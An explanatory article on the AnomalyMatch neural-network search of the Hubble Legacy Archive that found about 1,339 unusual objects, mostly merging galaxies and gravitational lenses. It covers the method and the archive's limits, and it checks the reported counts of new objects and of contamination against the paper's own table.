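# The rare objects AnomalyMatch found in the Hubble archive

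## Hubble's archive and what its images show

The Hubble Legacy Archive is the public store of processed observations from the Hubble Space Telescope. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency (ESA) searched 99.6 million small images from it with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and picked out nearly 1,400 unusual objects. For more than 800 of these they found no earlier published work. O'Ryan and Gómez posted a preprint in May 2025. The journal version, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts*, came out in *Astronomy & Astrophysics* in December 2025, and ESA and NASA announced the result on 27 January 2026. (The announcement in ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026) also gives 27 January as the day of publication, which is a mistake. The journal had accepted the paper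 on 13 October 2025.)

Most of the objects are galaxies that are colliding or have recently collided. ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026) also lists galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them, "jellyfish" galaxies that trail gas, planet-forming discs seen edge-on, and several dozen objects that fit no known class.

### Targets and their backgrounds

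Hubble, a joint project of NASA and ESA, went into orbit on 24 April 1990. Above the atmosphere, it takes much sharper pictures than a telescope of its modest size could take from the ground. It observes specific targets that astronomers propose, rather than scanning the sky, and most proposals are rejected. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the telescope's science operations, received 833 proposals for the observing year that began in November 2025. Astronomers requested 18,516 orbits, but only 2,700 were available, according to STScI's *HST Overview and Status*.

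By early 2025 Hubble had made nearly 1.7 million observations of about 55,000 targets, according to AURA, an American astronomy consortium. In *Version 1 of the Hubble Source Catalog*, Whitmore, Allam and colleagues (2016) describe Hubble's observations as "pencil-beam" and put their coverage at about 0.1% of the sky. Exposure times range from under a second to a week, so some patches are imaged far more deeply than others.

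A target rarely fills the picture, though. The camera that took the searched images covers a square of sky 202 arcseconds on a side, according to STScI's *1.1 Instrument Design and Capabilities*. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds wide. Each image in the search, a "cutout" centred on one catalogued source, is 7.5 arcseconds on a side, so about 725 would tile a single camera field. An astronomer who requested an image of one small galaxy therefore also received enough surrounding sky to fill hundreds of cutouts. A long exposure shows many galaxies in that sky. The Hubble Ultra-Deep Field, a patch somewhat smaller than one camera field, contains an estimated 10,000 galaxies.

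O'Ryan and Gómez point out that any unusual object in such an archive is therefore either the target of an observation or something that happened to be in the background. The proportion of each varies by type of object. Edge-on planet-forming discs are so sought after that hardly any appear by accident, while a pair of colliding galaxies can go unnoticed in the corner of almost any deep image.

*Harnessing the Hubble Space Telescope Archives* (O'Ryan, Merín and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier search for interacting galaxies in images from the same camera and filter. It found 21,926 systems, often in the background of well-known deep surveys. Two standard databases of published objects held no reference for 65% of them. Someone may still have seen these galaxies, or published on them in a form that a search by position would miss.

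The number of images made searching the archive by eye impractical. One person viewing one cutout a second, eight hours a day, would need about 3,460 working days to get through the 99.6 million cutouts, or a little over thirteen years with weekends off. A dozen specialists could in principle finish in just over a year, but a second is too short to judge a faint arc, and the work would probably be hard to fund.

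Astronomers usually rely on volunteers to sort large sets of images. In Galaxy Zoo, members of the public classify pictures of galaxies online. O'Ryan and colleagues counted 1,367,760 labelled images across its major projects by 2023. The cutouts outnumber those images 73 to 1. O'Ryan and Gómez add that "odd" is a subjective label and that volunteers may recognise anomalies less reliably than specialists. The second point is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it.

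### Thirty-five years of archive, under nineteen of images

The press releases emphasize the archive's age. In the ESA/Hubble announcement, O'Ryan says the observations "now stretch back 35 years", and STScI's *AI Unlocks Hundreds of Cosmic Anomalies in Hubble Archive* (2026) refers to a "35-year archive". Both statements are true of the archive, but neither describes the images used in the search. NASA's *AI Unlocks Hundreds of Cosmic Anomalies in Hubble Archive* goes further and calls it a systematic search of "the entire dataset", which is wrong, although the journal paper describes the search in nearly the same words.

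The search used about 10,000 observations from one camera, the Advanced Camera for Surveys, in its wide-field mode and with one filter, F814W. Astronauts installed the camera on 7 March 2002, according to *Chapter 1* of STScI's camera handbook, so the search includes no images from Hubble's first twelve years. The wide-field channel failed in January 2007 and stayed out of service until a repair in May 2009.

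The end date is less certain. O'Ryan and Gómez reused cutouts from the interacting-galaxy search, which appeared in March 2023, so none of the images can be later than that. At most, the images cover just under nineteen years of the camera's working time. The real span is probably shorter, because the cutout positions come from the Hubble Source Catalog, which includes images only some time after they are taken. For this camera, Version 1 included only images that were public by February 2011. It listed 30 million objects, too few for 99.6 million cutouts, so the search must have used a later version.

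The choice of filter was practical. F814W had the most files, 9,527 of them, against about 6,000 for the runner-up, and keeping to one camera and one filter makes the images comparable with each other. It also leaves a great deal out. Version 1 of the source catalogue alone drew on 112 combinations of detector and filter, and the search used one. An object that Hubble recorded only in ultraviolet light, or only with another camera, had no chance of turning up. (It would be unfair to set the 10,000 observations against Hubble's 1.7 million, however. Each of the 10,000 is a finished image that can combine several exposures.)

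### What one filter records

The number in the filter's name is its nominal wavelength, 814 nanometres, and the W stands for "wide". STScI's *5.1 Imaging Overview* gives a centre of 833 nanometres and a width of 251, so the filter passes light from roughly 710 to 960 nanometres, from the deepest red the eye can see into the near-infrared.

A cutout is a grid of 150 by 150 pixels, and the value of each pixel is the amount of light recorded from a patch of sky 0.05 arcseconds wide. An astronomer can use the grid to study an object's shape, position and brightness. Shape matters most here because O'Ryan and Gómez define an anomaly by its morphology, meaning its visible form and structure. Positions are accurate to about 0.1 arcseconds, or two pixels, for most catalogued sources. Measuring brightness exactly requires the calibrated archive image.

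The search used only images taken through the F814W filter, so it had no information about colour, which comes from comparing brightness through different filters. Suppose two galaxies look equally bright in F814W, each registering 1,000 units, but through a blue filter one registers 900 and the other 150. The first is probably full of young, hot stars, and the second old, dusty or very distant. The pictures NASA released show blue knots and an orange galaxy, colours that require exposures through at least one more filter.

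The images also do not show how far away a galaxy is. A galaxy three times as far away as another and nine times as luminous looks equally bright. (The ratio is different at very large distances, but the ambiguity remains.) Apparent size does not reveal distance either, since a small nearby galaxy and a large distant one can cover the same number of pixels.

An image also does not show motion. A galaxy a billion light years away that crosses the sky at 1,000 kilometres per second shifts by about 1/3600 of a Hubble pixel in twenty years, which is too little for the same camera to detect.

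### Spectra and redshift

For distance and motion astronomers turn to a spectrum, which is light spread out by wavelength. Atoms emit and absorb at fixed wavelengths, and these show up in a spectrum as bright or dark lines. Hot hydrogen, for example, emits strongly at 656.3 nanometres. As the universe expands it stretches the light that crosses it, so the lines from a distant galaxy arrive at longer wavelengths than they started with. The redshift, *z*, measures the stretch:

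*z* = (observed wavelength − emitted wavelength) / emitted wavelength

If the hydrogen line arrives at 787.6 nanometres, *z* is 0.2. A galaxy with a larger redshift is more distant, and we see it at an earlier time because its light has taken longer to arrive. With the expansion rate and matter density that O'Ryan and colleagues adopted in 2023, light from a galaxy at *z* = 0.1 has travelled for about 1.3 billion years, and light from *z* = 1 for nearly eight billion. Motion through space also shifts the lines slightly, which lets astronomers measure a galaxy's rotation or the speed of one galaxy past another.

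Redshift also changes what a cutout shows. At *z* = 0.1, its 7.5 arcseconds span about 45,000 light years, less than half the width of the Milky Way's disc, so a large galaxy extends past the edges. At *z* = 1, the same frame spans nearly 200,000 light years, more than enough to fit a whole galaxy. Light that reaches Hubble at 833 nanometres from *z* = 1 was emitted at about 417 nanometres, as violet light, which comes mainly from young stars. A distant galaxy can therefore look patchier in F814W than it would from close by, because the image emphasises its regions of recent star formation.

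O'Ryan and Gómez had no redshifts when they trained the network and ran the search. Two galaxies that appear side by side in a cutout may well be pulling on each other if their redshifts are 0.300 and 0.301. If their redshifts are 0.30 and 0.70, they are billions of light years apart and merely share a line of sight. The image might look much the same in either case, so an object identified by appearance alone, with no spectrum, model or other supporting data, is only a candidate.

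### Ordinary galaxies, clusters and dark matter

Most large galaxies are spirals or ellipticals, and unusual objects are judged against these two types. A spiral is a flat, rotating disc of stars, gas and dust, usually with a rounded bulge at the centre, and new stars form along its arms. Its appearance depends heavily on the viewing angle. One of the finds in NASA's pictures is a spiral seen edge-on, which looks like a thin white bar with a bright core. An elliptical is a smooth, rounded collection of mostly old stars, with little cold gas left to make new ones. Through a single filter it looks like a featureless glow that fades outwards, so anything sharp beside it, such as an arc or a second core, stands out.

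Some galaxies belong to clusters, where gravity holds hundreds or thousands of them together. The space between these galaxies contains a thin gas at tens of millions of degrees, which astronomers call the intracluster medium. In a large cluster, this gas has more mass than all the stars combined. It shines in X-rays, so an F814W image does not show it. The image can show its effects, though, because a galaxy falling into a cluster meets the gas as a headwind, which can strip away the galaxy's own gas.

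Stars and gas together make up only a small part of a cluster's mass. Its galaxies move so fast, and its gas is so hot, that both would have escaped long ago if the visible matter supplied all the gravity. Most astronomers conclude that the rest is dark matter, which neither emits nor absorbs light and can be detected only through its gravity. It accounts for roughly five-sixths of all the matter in the universe. Each galaxy sits inside a much larger clump of dark matter, called a halo, and a cluster has a halo of its own.

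Astronomers can learn things from rare objects that they can't learn from ordinary galaxies. Some objects are rare because they are brief stages in a galaxy's life. Suppose a collision leaves visible tails of stars for 500 million years, and a typical galaxy goes through one such collision in ten billion years. Then about one galaxy in twenty shows tails at any given moment, and shorter stages are proportionally rarer. No one can watch a whole collision, so astronomers piece the sequence together from many galaxies at different points in it. Other objects are rare because they depend on a chance alignment. When one galaxy lies almost exactly behind another, the gravity of the nearer one bends the light of the farther one. The amount of bending depends on all the mass in front, including dark matter, so astronomers can measure that mass in a way they couldn't if nothing lay behind the nearer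 galaxy. Rarity also makes it hard to train an ordinary image classifier, which learns from large sets of labelled examples. O'Ryan and Gómez note that a dataset may contain fewer than ten examples of some of these objects.

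## How 99.6 million images were reduced to 1,339 objects

O'Ryan and Gómez started with the cutouts from the earlier search for interacting galaxies. They trained a network on a small labelled set, ranked all 99.6 million cutouts by its output, and sorted the top of the list by eye. Each step has a practical reason, but each also loses some objects or lets in some errors.

### From catalogue entries to cutouts

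Detecting every source in about 10,000 large images takes a lot of computing, so O'Ryan and colleagues (2023) took positions from the Hubble Source Catalog instead. Whitmore and colleagues had built that catalogue with SExtractor, a program that picks out groups of pixels brighter than the surrounding sky, in most cases by at least three times the background noise. O'Ryan's team kept only sources flagged as "extended", meaning wider than the point of light that a single star makes, which removed most stars. An unusual object that was too faint for the catalogue or looked like a point therefore has no cutout of its own, though it may still appear near the edge of a neighbour's.

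The team counted 126 million extended sources, but O'Ryan and Gómez give 99.6 million for what should be the same dataset and do not explain the difference.

Every cutout is a greyscale JPEG of the same size. The fixed size simplifies processing, but a large nearby galaxy overflows the frame, so its cutout shows little of its structure. The JPEG format saves storage space by discarding fine detail.

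The contrast settings matter more. Turning measured brightness into a picture requires choosing which values to show as black and which as white. O'Ryan and colleagues did this automatically, with one fixed contrast setting for every image, and spread the values in between evenly over the available greys. A greyscale JPEG has 256 levels, so a tail of gas and stars with 1% of the brightness that counts as white is only two or three levels above a black sky, and compression may blur even that difference. The settings work well for the main body of a galaxy, but O'Ryan and Gómez acknowledge that they do not suit faint, spread-out features, and that this may have affected the detection of jellyfish galaxies in particular.

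SExtractor can also wrongly treat a bright clump in a spiral arm as a separate source, so one galaxy ends up with several catalogue entries and cutouts, each with a different centre. O'Ryan and Gómez call this "shredding". They found that the largest galaxies could appear up to five times. Beyond a redshift of 0.2, where galaxies look smaller, a minority appeared up to three times. The catalogue has an identifier for grouping duplicates, but the 2023 team chose not to rely on it because grouping entries too early could have thrown away one of two colliding galaxies, or the second core of a pair that had nearly merged. The team left the duplicates in the dataset until the network had scored it.

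In crowded regions SExtractor does the opposite and blends many stars into one extended source. Hubble has taken deep images of the Andromeda galaxy, the Magellanic Clouds and globular clusters (dense balls of old stars), and cutouts from these places often show only stars. Whitmore and colleagues noticed the problem in version 1 of the catalogue, where the software merged areas of bright background into large "extended" objects and missed obvious stars. The problem also affected the earlier search, where the first version of the network gave star fields very high scores and the team had to add 1,250 of them to the training set as counter-examples.

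A program that only looked for images unlike the rest would also pick out telescope faults and odd arrangements of stars, so someone has to specify which unusual things are interesting.

### Training with few labels

*AnomalyMatch* (Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full. A journal accepted the paper on 15 June 2026, half a year after the Hubble results appeared. AnomalyMatch sorts images into two classes, anomaly and nominal, and gives each image an anomaly score between 0 and 1. It is built around EfficientNet, a compact neural network that can already detect edges and textures because it was first trained on everyday photographs. Training for AnomalyMatch then adjusts all of the network's layers.

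A network of this kind has millions of adjustable numbers, so it can easily memorise a handful of labelled examples and learn nothing general. AnomalyMatch reduces this risk with semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones together. Training consists of adjusting the network to reduce a single number, the loss:

L = L_sup + λ · L_unsup

L_sup covers the labelled images. If the network gives an image the score *p*, the image adds −ln(*p*) to the loss when a person has labelled it an anomaly, and −ln(1 − *p*) when a person has labelled it nominal. An image labelled an anomaly therefore adds 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. L_unsup applies the same kind of penalty to unlabelled images, using the network's own confident guesses as labels. The factor λ sets the weight of L_unsup, and Gómez and colleagues set it to 1.

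Given an unlabelled cutout of an ordinary spiral galaxy, the program makes two copies. It changes the first only slightly, by flipping it or trimming the edges, and the network gives this copy a score of, say, 0.02, which means 98% confidence in "nominal". This is above the threshold of about 95%, so the program uses "nominal" as a provisional label, or pseudo-label. It distorts the second copy heavily, by rotating, shearing or shifting it, changing its brightness and contrast, or reducing the number of greys. If the network scores this copy 0.30, the loss against the pseudo-label is −ln(0.70), or 0.36, and the program adjusts the network slightly so that the distorted copy would score lower next time. If the first copy had scored 0.40, the confidence in "nominal" would have been only 60%, and the image would have added nothing to the loss in that step.

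This teaches the network, using unlabelled images, that a galaxy's class does not depend on its orientation or the brightness of the picture. (Astrobites' *1,339 of These Are Not Like the Others* wrongly describes the altered images as already labelled.) The method can also reinforce the network's mistakes, because a confident mistake becomes a pseudo-label too. If the network scores a star field 0.97, training pushes the scores of distorted copies of that star field towards 1. Heavy distortion may also remove faint evidence. For example, reducing the number of greys may erase the one tail that made a galaxy unusual.

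The scarcity of anomalies also means a network can be accurate without finding any. The Hubble search began with three labelled anomalies and 128 nominal images, so a network that called everything nominal would have been right 97.7% of the time. To prevent this, the program draws anomalies for training far more often than their share of the images. If it draws both classes equally often, each anomaly comes up about 43 times as often as any one nominal image. The network is then trained on a sample in which anomalies are much more common than they really are, so O'Ryan and Gómez warn that its scores are not probabilities and use them only to rank images.

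The final round of training used 1,400 labelled images and about 99,000 unlabelled ones, roughly one in a thousand of the archive's cutouts, and took less than four hours. A larger pool of unlabelled images would not necessarily have helped, because each image would have been used too rarely for the network to learn much from it. If the pool was a random selection, only about five of its images would have ranked among the top 5,000 in the archive. The network must have used the unlabelled images mostly to learn what ordinary cutouts look like.

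### A hunt for discs that changed its aim

O'Ryan and Gómez originally wanted to find more edge-on protoplanetary discs, the discs of gas and dust around young stars in which planets form. Seen from the side, such a disc appears as a dark lane between two bright lobes, a shape they compare to a hamburger or a butterfly. They started with three anomalies, all edge-on discs, and 128 nominal images, which they picked by eye from a random selection. The nominal images showed single galaxies, star fields and image faults. As ESA says, the finished AnomalyMatch network was trained to recognise a wider range of rare objects, including jellyfish galaxies and gravitational arcs.

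From there they built up the labelled set by active learning. After each round of training, the program ranks a pool of unlabelled images and shows the highest-scoring ones to the user, who marks them as anomalous or nominal. The program adds these labels to the training set for the next round. This takes much less effort than searching at random. If one cutout in 20,000 is anomalous, a person looking at one random cutout a second would need about five and a half hours, on average, to find a single example. Gómez and colleagues also report that one or two labelled examples of an image fault are enough to push similar faults down the ranking.

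The drawback is that the user mostly sees images the network already scores highly. If an unusual object has a low score, the user doesn't see it or add it to the training set, so its score stays low. The program can also show images from the middle or bottom of the ranking, but O'Ryan and Gómez describe labelling from the top.

The search found few discs. Hubble has seldom observed them through the F814W filter, and the known ones soon became part of the training set. But colliding galaxies, gravitational lenses and jellyfish galaxies scored highly, and the two researchers began to label these as anomalies too. By the end, the training set held 1,025 nominal images and 375 anomalies, including 178 mergers and 63 lenses. The researchers labelled the anomalies by appearance, without checking the literature, so a few labels may be wrong. Gómez and colleagues did not test how much wrong labels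 affect the network.

The change of aim affected the final catalogue, because a different set of labels would have produced a different catalogue from the same images. Mergers make up 47% of both the anomalies in the training set and the final 1,339 objects. The match may be partly a coincidence, since mergers are also the most common of these types in the sky.

### The top 5,000

The two researchers' 2026 CERN Courier article, *A thousand anomalies hiding in plain sight*, reports that the finished network scored all the cutouts in 2.5 days on a single graphics processor, or about 460 images a second. The slowest part was loading the images into memory. The work ran on ESA Datalabs, a platform that gives programs direct access to the archive, so nobody had to download terabytes of data.

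Most scores were close to zero. In a random sample of about 500,000 cutouts, star fields scored lowest, ordinary galaxies somewhat higher, and disturbed or oddly shaped galaxies near 1. The scores are not probabilities, so no particular value separates anomalies from ordinary objects. O'Ryan and Gómez took the 5,000 highest-scoring cutouts from the full set, about one in 20,000.

The cutoff at rank 5,000 reflects how much a person can inspect, and many more anomalies probably rank below it. Only about one in eight of the objects that survived the next step turned out to be ordinary, and that share should have been much higher if the network had been running out of anomalies by that rank. The earlier search also found 21,926 interacting systems in the same archive images, compared with 629 mergers here. The comparison is rough because the two searches used different networks and different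 cuts, but it leaves little doubt that most of the mergers are further down the list.

O'Ryan and Gómez then removed duplicates by merging all entries within 10 arcseconds of one another, which reduced the 5,000 to 1,339, an average of 3.7 entries per object. They attribute the duplicates to shredding. But shredding alone seems too little to explain an average that high, because they put the maximum at five entries for the largest galaxies and three for smaller ones. Neighbouring sources probably contributed too. In 2023 O'Ryan and colleagues noticed that their network gave a high score to any cutout that contained an interacting galaxy, even when the galaxy was not at the centre. AnomalyMatch also scores the whole picture, so one striking merger could put several cutouts centred on neighbouring sources into the top 5,000. The earlier search had almost the same average, about 3.6 entries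 per object.

The 10-arcsecond merging distance is twice the 5 arcseconds that the earlier team chose after 1.5 left duplicates. The larger value makes geometrical sense because two cutouts can show the same small object when their centres are up to 10.6 arcseconds apart, the diagonal of the frame. O'Ryan and Gómez give a different reason, that two separate anomalies are unlikely to lie so close together. They would be right if anomalies were scattered at random, because 1,339 objects spread over the area of 10,000 camera fields would produce about one such pair by chance. But a galaxy cluster can hold several lensed arcs and stripped galaxies close together, so the merging may have removed real objects there. Arcs around clusters can also be longer than 10 arcseconds, so the researchers checked by hand that the 39 arcs in their list were all different.

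O'Ryan then classified the 1,339 objects alone, using their appearance and any published work on them. Having one classifier keeps the standard fairly consistent, but nobody can tell how often another astronomer would have chosen a different class. After the 2023 search, in which O'Ryan also did the final sorting alone by eye, the team reclassified random batches of 500 and estimated that about 3% of the accepted systems were wrong. O'Ryan and Gómez report no such check for the new catalogue.

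### Tests on images with known answers

Nobody knows how many anomalies the Hubble archive holds, so the fraction the network recovers cannot be measured from the search. Gómez and colleagues instead tested the method on three fully labelled datasets. They hid most of the labels and trained the network in three short cycles. After each cycle they revealed the labels of the ten highest-scoring anomalies and the ten highest-scoring normal images, to imitate a user's corrections.

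The first dataset, miniImageNet, contains 65,000 everyday photographs in 100 classes. The team treated one class at a time as the anomaly, using guitars, hourglasses, printers, pianos or oranges. The second, GalaxyMNIST, contains 10,000 galaxy pictures in four equal classes, and the team again treated one class at a time as the anomaly. The third contains about 65,000 galaxies from Galaxy Zoo. The team counted a galaxy as an anomaly if at least 90% of the volunteers had called it "odd", and 924 galaxies qualified.

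The table below gives three measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image, so guessing gives 0.5. Precision is the share of selected images that are anomalies. AUPRC is the average precision going down the ranked list until every anomaly has been found, and guessing gives the share of anomalies in the dataset. The last column is the precision among the highest-scoring 1% of images.

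| Dataset | Share of anomalies | Labels at the start (anomalies / normal) | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1% | 5 / 495 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 76% |
| GalaxyMNIST | 25% | 10 / 30 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 94% |
| Galaxy Zoo | about 1.4% | 200 / 200 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Galaxy Zoo | about 1.4% | 6 / 394 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 12% |

The first two rows probably overstate the method's performance. The network was first trained on ImageNet, the larger collection from which miniImageNet comes, so it had an advantage with guitars and oranges. In GalaxyMNIST a quarter of the images are anomalies, so the task is closer to ordinary classification than to a search for something rare.

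The last row is the closest to the Hubble search, with galaxies, rare targets and only six labelled examples. About one in eight of the top-ranked images met the standard for an anomaly. (The paper's text gives 19% for this set-up, but that is the average over all the Galaxy Zoo set-ups in its table.) Gómez and colleagues attribute part of the low figure to the rule that 90% of volunteers had to find a galaxy odd. When they lowered the threshold to 70%, 928 of the top 2,000 images counted as odd, compared with 154 at 95%. So many of the images counted as errors under the 90% rule were galaxies that most volunteers had found odd.

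The team also used the Galaxy Zoo images to compare AnomalyMatch with Astronomaly, an older program that looks for outliers among measured features of galaxies and also learns from a user's feedback. They took Astronomaly's results from a published graph rather than rerunning it. Starting with 200 labelled anomalies, AnomalyMatch recovered fewer odd galaxies than Astronomaly near the top of the ranking and more further down. The team calls the two comparable, which seems fair overall. But the top of the ranking matters most in a search like the Hubble one, because O'Ryan and Gómez looked at only the top 0.005%.

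On miniImageNet, AnomalyMatch's AUPRC was 0.35 with one labelled anomaly at the start, 0.76 with five and 0.80 with ten, so the first few examples matter much more than later ones. In another test, longer training made the results worse, probably because the network began to memorise its labels. Gómez and colleagues recommend about 100 training steps per cycle, although in their own table 50 steps did slightly better on every measure that wasn't already at its maximum.

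In all of these tests, at least about one image in a hundred was an anomaly. The team accepts that performance could change significantly when anomalies are much rarer, as they are in the Hubble archive.

O'Ryan and Gómez made one check on the Hubble images themselves, to see whether the network was responding to the unusual object or to something incidental, such as the background. For five cutouts they drew saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel raised or lowered the score. The important pixels lay along the arc in a lens, along the streams of stars pulled out by gravity in a merger, and across the butterfly shape in a disc. The fourth image was a false positive, an ordinary galaxy with a high score. The network had responded to its bright core and a loosely wound spiral arm, which looks a lot like a stream from a collision. The fifth was a star field, and most of its pixels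 had lowered the score. These patterns are sensible, and a person might make the same mistake. But five images chosen by the researchers cannot rule out that the network relied on irrelevant features in others of the 99.6 million.

### Objects the network had never seen

The researchers also report that the network found types of object they had given it no examples of. If this held in general, gaps in the training set would not matter much.

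O'Ryan and Gómez give the lensed quasar as an example. A quasar is the extremely bright centre of a distant galaxy, and when another galaxy lies in front of it, that galaxy's gravity can split the quasar's light into several points, often four in a cross. In CERN Courier, the two researchers write that the network recovered five lensed quasars without any in its training set. In their journal article, they write instead that lensed quasars scored highly in the first rounds of training, that they then added one to the training set, and that the network went on to find four more. Only the early high scores show what the network could do without a lensed quasar to learn from. The researchers also point out that lensed quasars resemble objects the network did learn to recognise. They can have arcs, like other lenses, or several bright spots, like mergers.

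Early in the search, mergers and lenses began to score highly even though the only anomalies the network had seen were three discs, which don't look much like either. Perhaps, with so few anomalies to learn from, it mainly learned the appearance of the nominal images and gave high scores to whatever differed from them. The high-scoring images were a mixture, though, and people had to pick out the interesting ones. Between the first round and the last, the researchers added 372 anomalies and 897 nominal images to the training set, and many of those nominal images were added because they had wrongly scored highly.

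In the Galaxy Zoo test, Gómez and colleagues found 112 galaxies that AnomalyMatch had missed, scoring them below 0.2 even though more than 90% of volunteers had called them odd. Ring galaxies were prominent among them. The team thinks AnomalyMatch probably missed these because its training set contained none.

In their preprint, O'Ryan and Gómez wrote that AnomalyMatch "excelled" at detecting anomalies for which it had no examples. They dropped that sentence from the journal version, where they claim only that the network can extend to similar shapes and concede that it would probably miss objects that look fundamentally different from those in its training set. Such an object could score near zero and rank tens of millions of places below the 5,000 cutouts that made the list.

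## What the catalogue contains and how many objects are new

O'Ryan gave each of the 1,339 objects a single label. The table below shows O'Ryan and Gómez's totals for each label. "Referenced" means that they found earlier published work on the object. The last column is the number found minus the number referenced, and is not in their paper.

| Label | Meaning | Found | Referenced | Unreferenced |
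|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging galaxy | Galaxies colliding, or the disturbed result of a collision | 629 | 212 | 417 |
| Odd galaxy | Irregular, but not a match for any specific type | 164 | 60 | 104 |
| Nominal galaxy | An ordinary source with a high score | 163 | 60 | 103 |
| Gravitational lens | A galaxy whose gravity bends the light of one behind it | 140 | 54 | 86 |
| Unknown morphology | No recognisable type, and perhaps not a galaxy | 43 | 0 | 43 |
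| Gravitational arc | Light bent by a whole galaxy cluster | 39 | 19 | 20 |
| Overlapping galaxy | Two separate galaxies on one line of sight | 39 | 26 | 13 |
| Jellyfish galaxy | A galaxy losing its gas as it moves through a cluster | 35 | 17 | 18 |
| High-redshift galaxy | A barely detected source, presumed to be distant | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| Galaxy hosting a jet | A narrow stream of matter leaves the centre | 13 | 5 | 8 |
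| Ring galaxy | A ring of stars around a large gap in the disc | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Clumpy galaxy | A disc with several large knots of young stars | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Galaxy hosting an active nucleus | A bright central point, where a black hole draws in matter | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Lensed quasar | A quasar that a galaxy's gravity splits into several points | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Collisional ring galaxy | A ring made when one galaxy passes through another | 2 | 0 | 2 |
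| Edge-on protoplanetary disc | A planet-forming disc seen from the side | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Galaxy hosting a supernova | A galaxy with an exploding star | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Submillimetre galaxy | A dusty galaxy, bright at wavelengths just under a millimetre | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the rows | | 1,336 | 484 | 852 |

The table counts systems, so two colliding galaxies in one cutout make one entry. Some of the 629 mergers show only one disturbed galaxy. Each object has only one label, even where two would fit. A merger can contain an active nucleus, for instance, so the sample may well include more active nuclei than the eight labelled that way.

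O'Ryan labelled objects as supernovae or submillimetre galaxies only where published work supported it, because an F814W image alone can't identify either. All three objects with these labels therefore have references. The 43 unknown objects have none, since a paper on one of them would probably have identified it. The shares of 100% and 0% in these rows therefore result largely from how he assigned the labels.

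When O'Ryan found no literature on an object, he compared its appearance with that of referenced examples. For instance, only two of the galaxies with jets seem to have been known for their jets. After learning what those two looked like, he gave the same label to others. The reliability of a label on an unreferenced object therefore depends on how closely it resembles the referenced ones.

### From "nearly 1400" to 1,176

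ESA/Hubble announced "nearly 1400 anomalous objects" and wrote further down that "more than 1300 were true anomalies". Both phrases refer to the same number, 1,339, which ESA rounded up to 1,400 in its headline. This is the count after duplicates were removed and before O'Ryan rejected anything, so the two phrases don't mean that researchers inspected almost 1,400 objects and rejected a few dozen.

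O'Ryan then judged 163 of the 1,339 to be nominal, which leaves 1,176 anomalies. The press release's count of "more than 1300" true anomalies is therefore too high. The researchers make the same mistake in CERN Courier, where they call all 1,339 "anomalies" without mentioning the nominal ones. In the journal paper, O'Ryan and Gómez do report 1,176, but they call them "newly found", although their table lists references for more than 400 of them.

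The table's rows add up to 1,336, three short of 1,339. The missing three are probably in the data that O'Ryan and Gómez released on Zenodo, a public repository for research files. Their description there lists 37 jellyfish galaxies instead of 35, and one globular cluster, a type the table omits. Adding those three brings the total for the rows other than "nominal" to 1,176. The globular cluster would also explain why the paper gives the number of classes as 19 when its table has 18 rows. The total suggests that 37 is the correct count of jellyfish galaxies, though the paper gives 35 throughout.

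### The share of ordinary objects

The paper puts the contamination, the share of the sample that is not what the researchers wanted, at about 10%. But 163 out of 1,339 is 12%, which is the better figure to use.

Most of the nominal objects are very small sources that might be merging but show too little detail to tell. Others are star fields, or image faults that happen to line up with a point of light. Some of the small sources may be mergers, in which case 12% is slightly too high.

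The paper also calls this 12% share a "false positive rate", but statisticians use that term for the fraction of all ordinary images that the network wrongly picks out. If each nominal object accounted for 3.7 of the top 5,000 cutouts, the average for the whole list, then about 600 ordinary cutouts out of 99.6 million made the list, or 0.0006%. The 12% is the relevant figure for anyone using the catalogue, because it describes the objects on the list.

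Even the 12% figure includes only objects that O'Ryan recognised as ordinary. It leaves out any he mistook for something rare, such as a spiral arm he took for a lensed arc or two unrelated galaxies he took for a merger. Nobody has measured how often that happened.

The figure also depends on where he drew the line between "nominal" and "odd". O'Ryan and Gómez describe the odd galaxies as close to nominal and of little interest to other astronomers. Many belong to clusters and are slightly distorted by their surroundings. Counting them as contamination too doubles the share to 24%. Someone who wants only objects with a specific type would also drop the 43 unknowns, which leaves 966 of the 1,336 in the table, or 72%.

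### Training examples among the finds

The final training set contained 375 anomalies from the same archive. O'Ryan and Gómez do not state whether the 1,339 include these, and their paper contains evidence for both possibilities. The table's five lensed quasars seem to include the one from the training set, since the researchers found only four more after adding it. But the table seems to exclude the three edge-on discs from the start of the search, because it lists only two, which they call "further" discs in a caption.

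This doesn't affect whether an object is real or new to the literature. The researchers found nearly all of the training anomalies during the same project, and a merger they noticed in an early round is as good a find as one from the final ranking. It does affect how well the list measures the network's performance, because the network should give high scores to images it has already learned as anomalies. If all 375 are among the 1,339, that leaves at most 964 objects that the finished network had not already learned as anomalies, and the 163 nominal ones make up 17% of those. Contamination among such objects could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 17%.

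### Counting the unreferenced objects

O'Ryan and Gómez report that 811 of the objects, or about 65%, do not appear in the literature. These two figures don't agree, because 811 is 61% of 1,339 and 69% of 1,176. Neither matches their table, as simple arithmetic on its columns shows:

| Basis | Objects | Unreferenced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's text | 1,339 | 811 | 61% |
| All rows of the table | 1,336 | 852 | 64% |
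| All rows except "nominal" | 1,173 | 749 | 64% |

The last row shows that 749 unusual objects had no earlier publication. The three objects missing from the table could raise that to 752 at most, so "about 750" is a fair summary. The percentage in the paper is nearly right, but the press releases' "more than 800" is too high unless it includes ordinary sources.

The table is also more reliable than the figure of 811 because it agrees with the paper's abstract. The abstract lists 417 new mergers, 86 new candidate lenses and 18 new jellyfish galaxies, the same numbers that subtraction gives.

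It is unclear how the researchers arrived at 811. They may have left out the 43 unknown objects, since 852 minus 43 is 809, and the three missing objects could raise that to as many as 812. But this is a guess, and such a count would still include 103 nominal sources.

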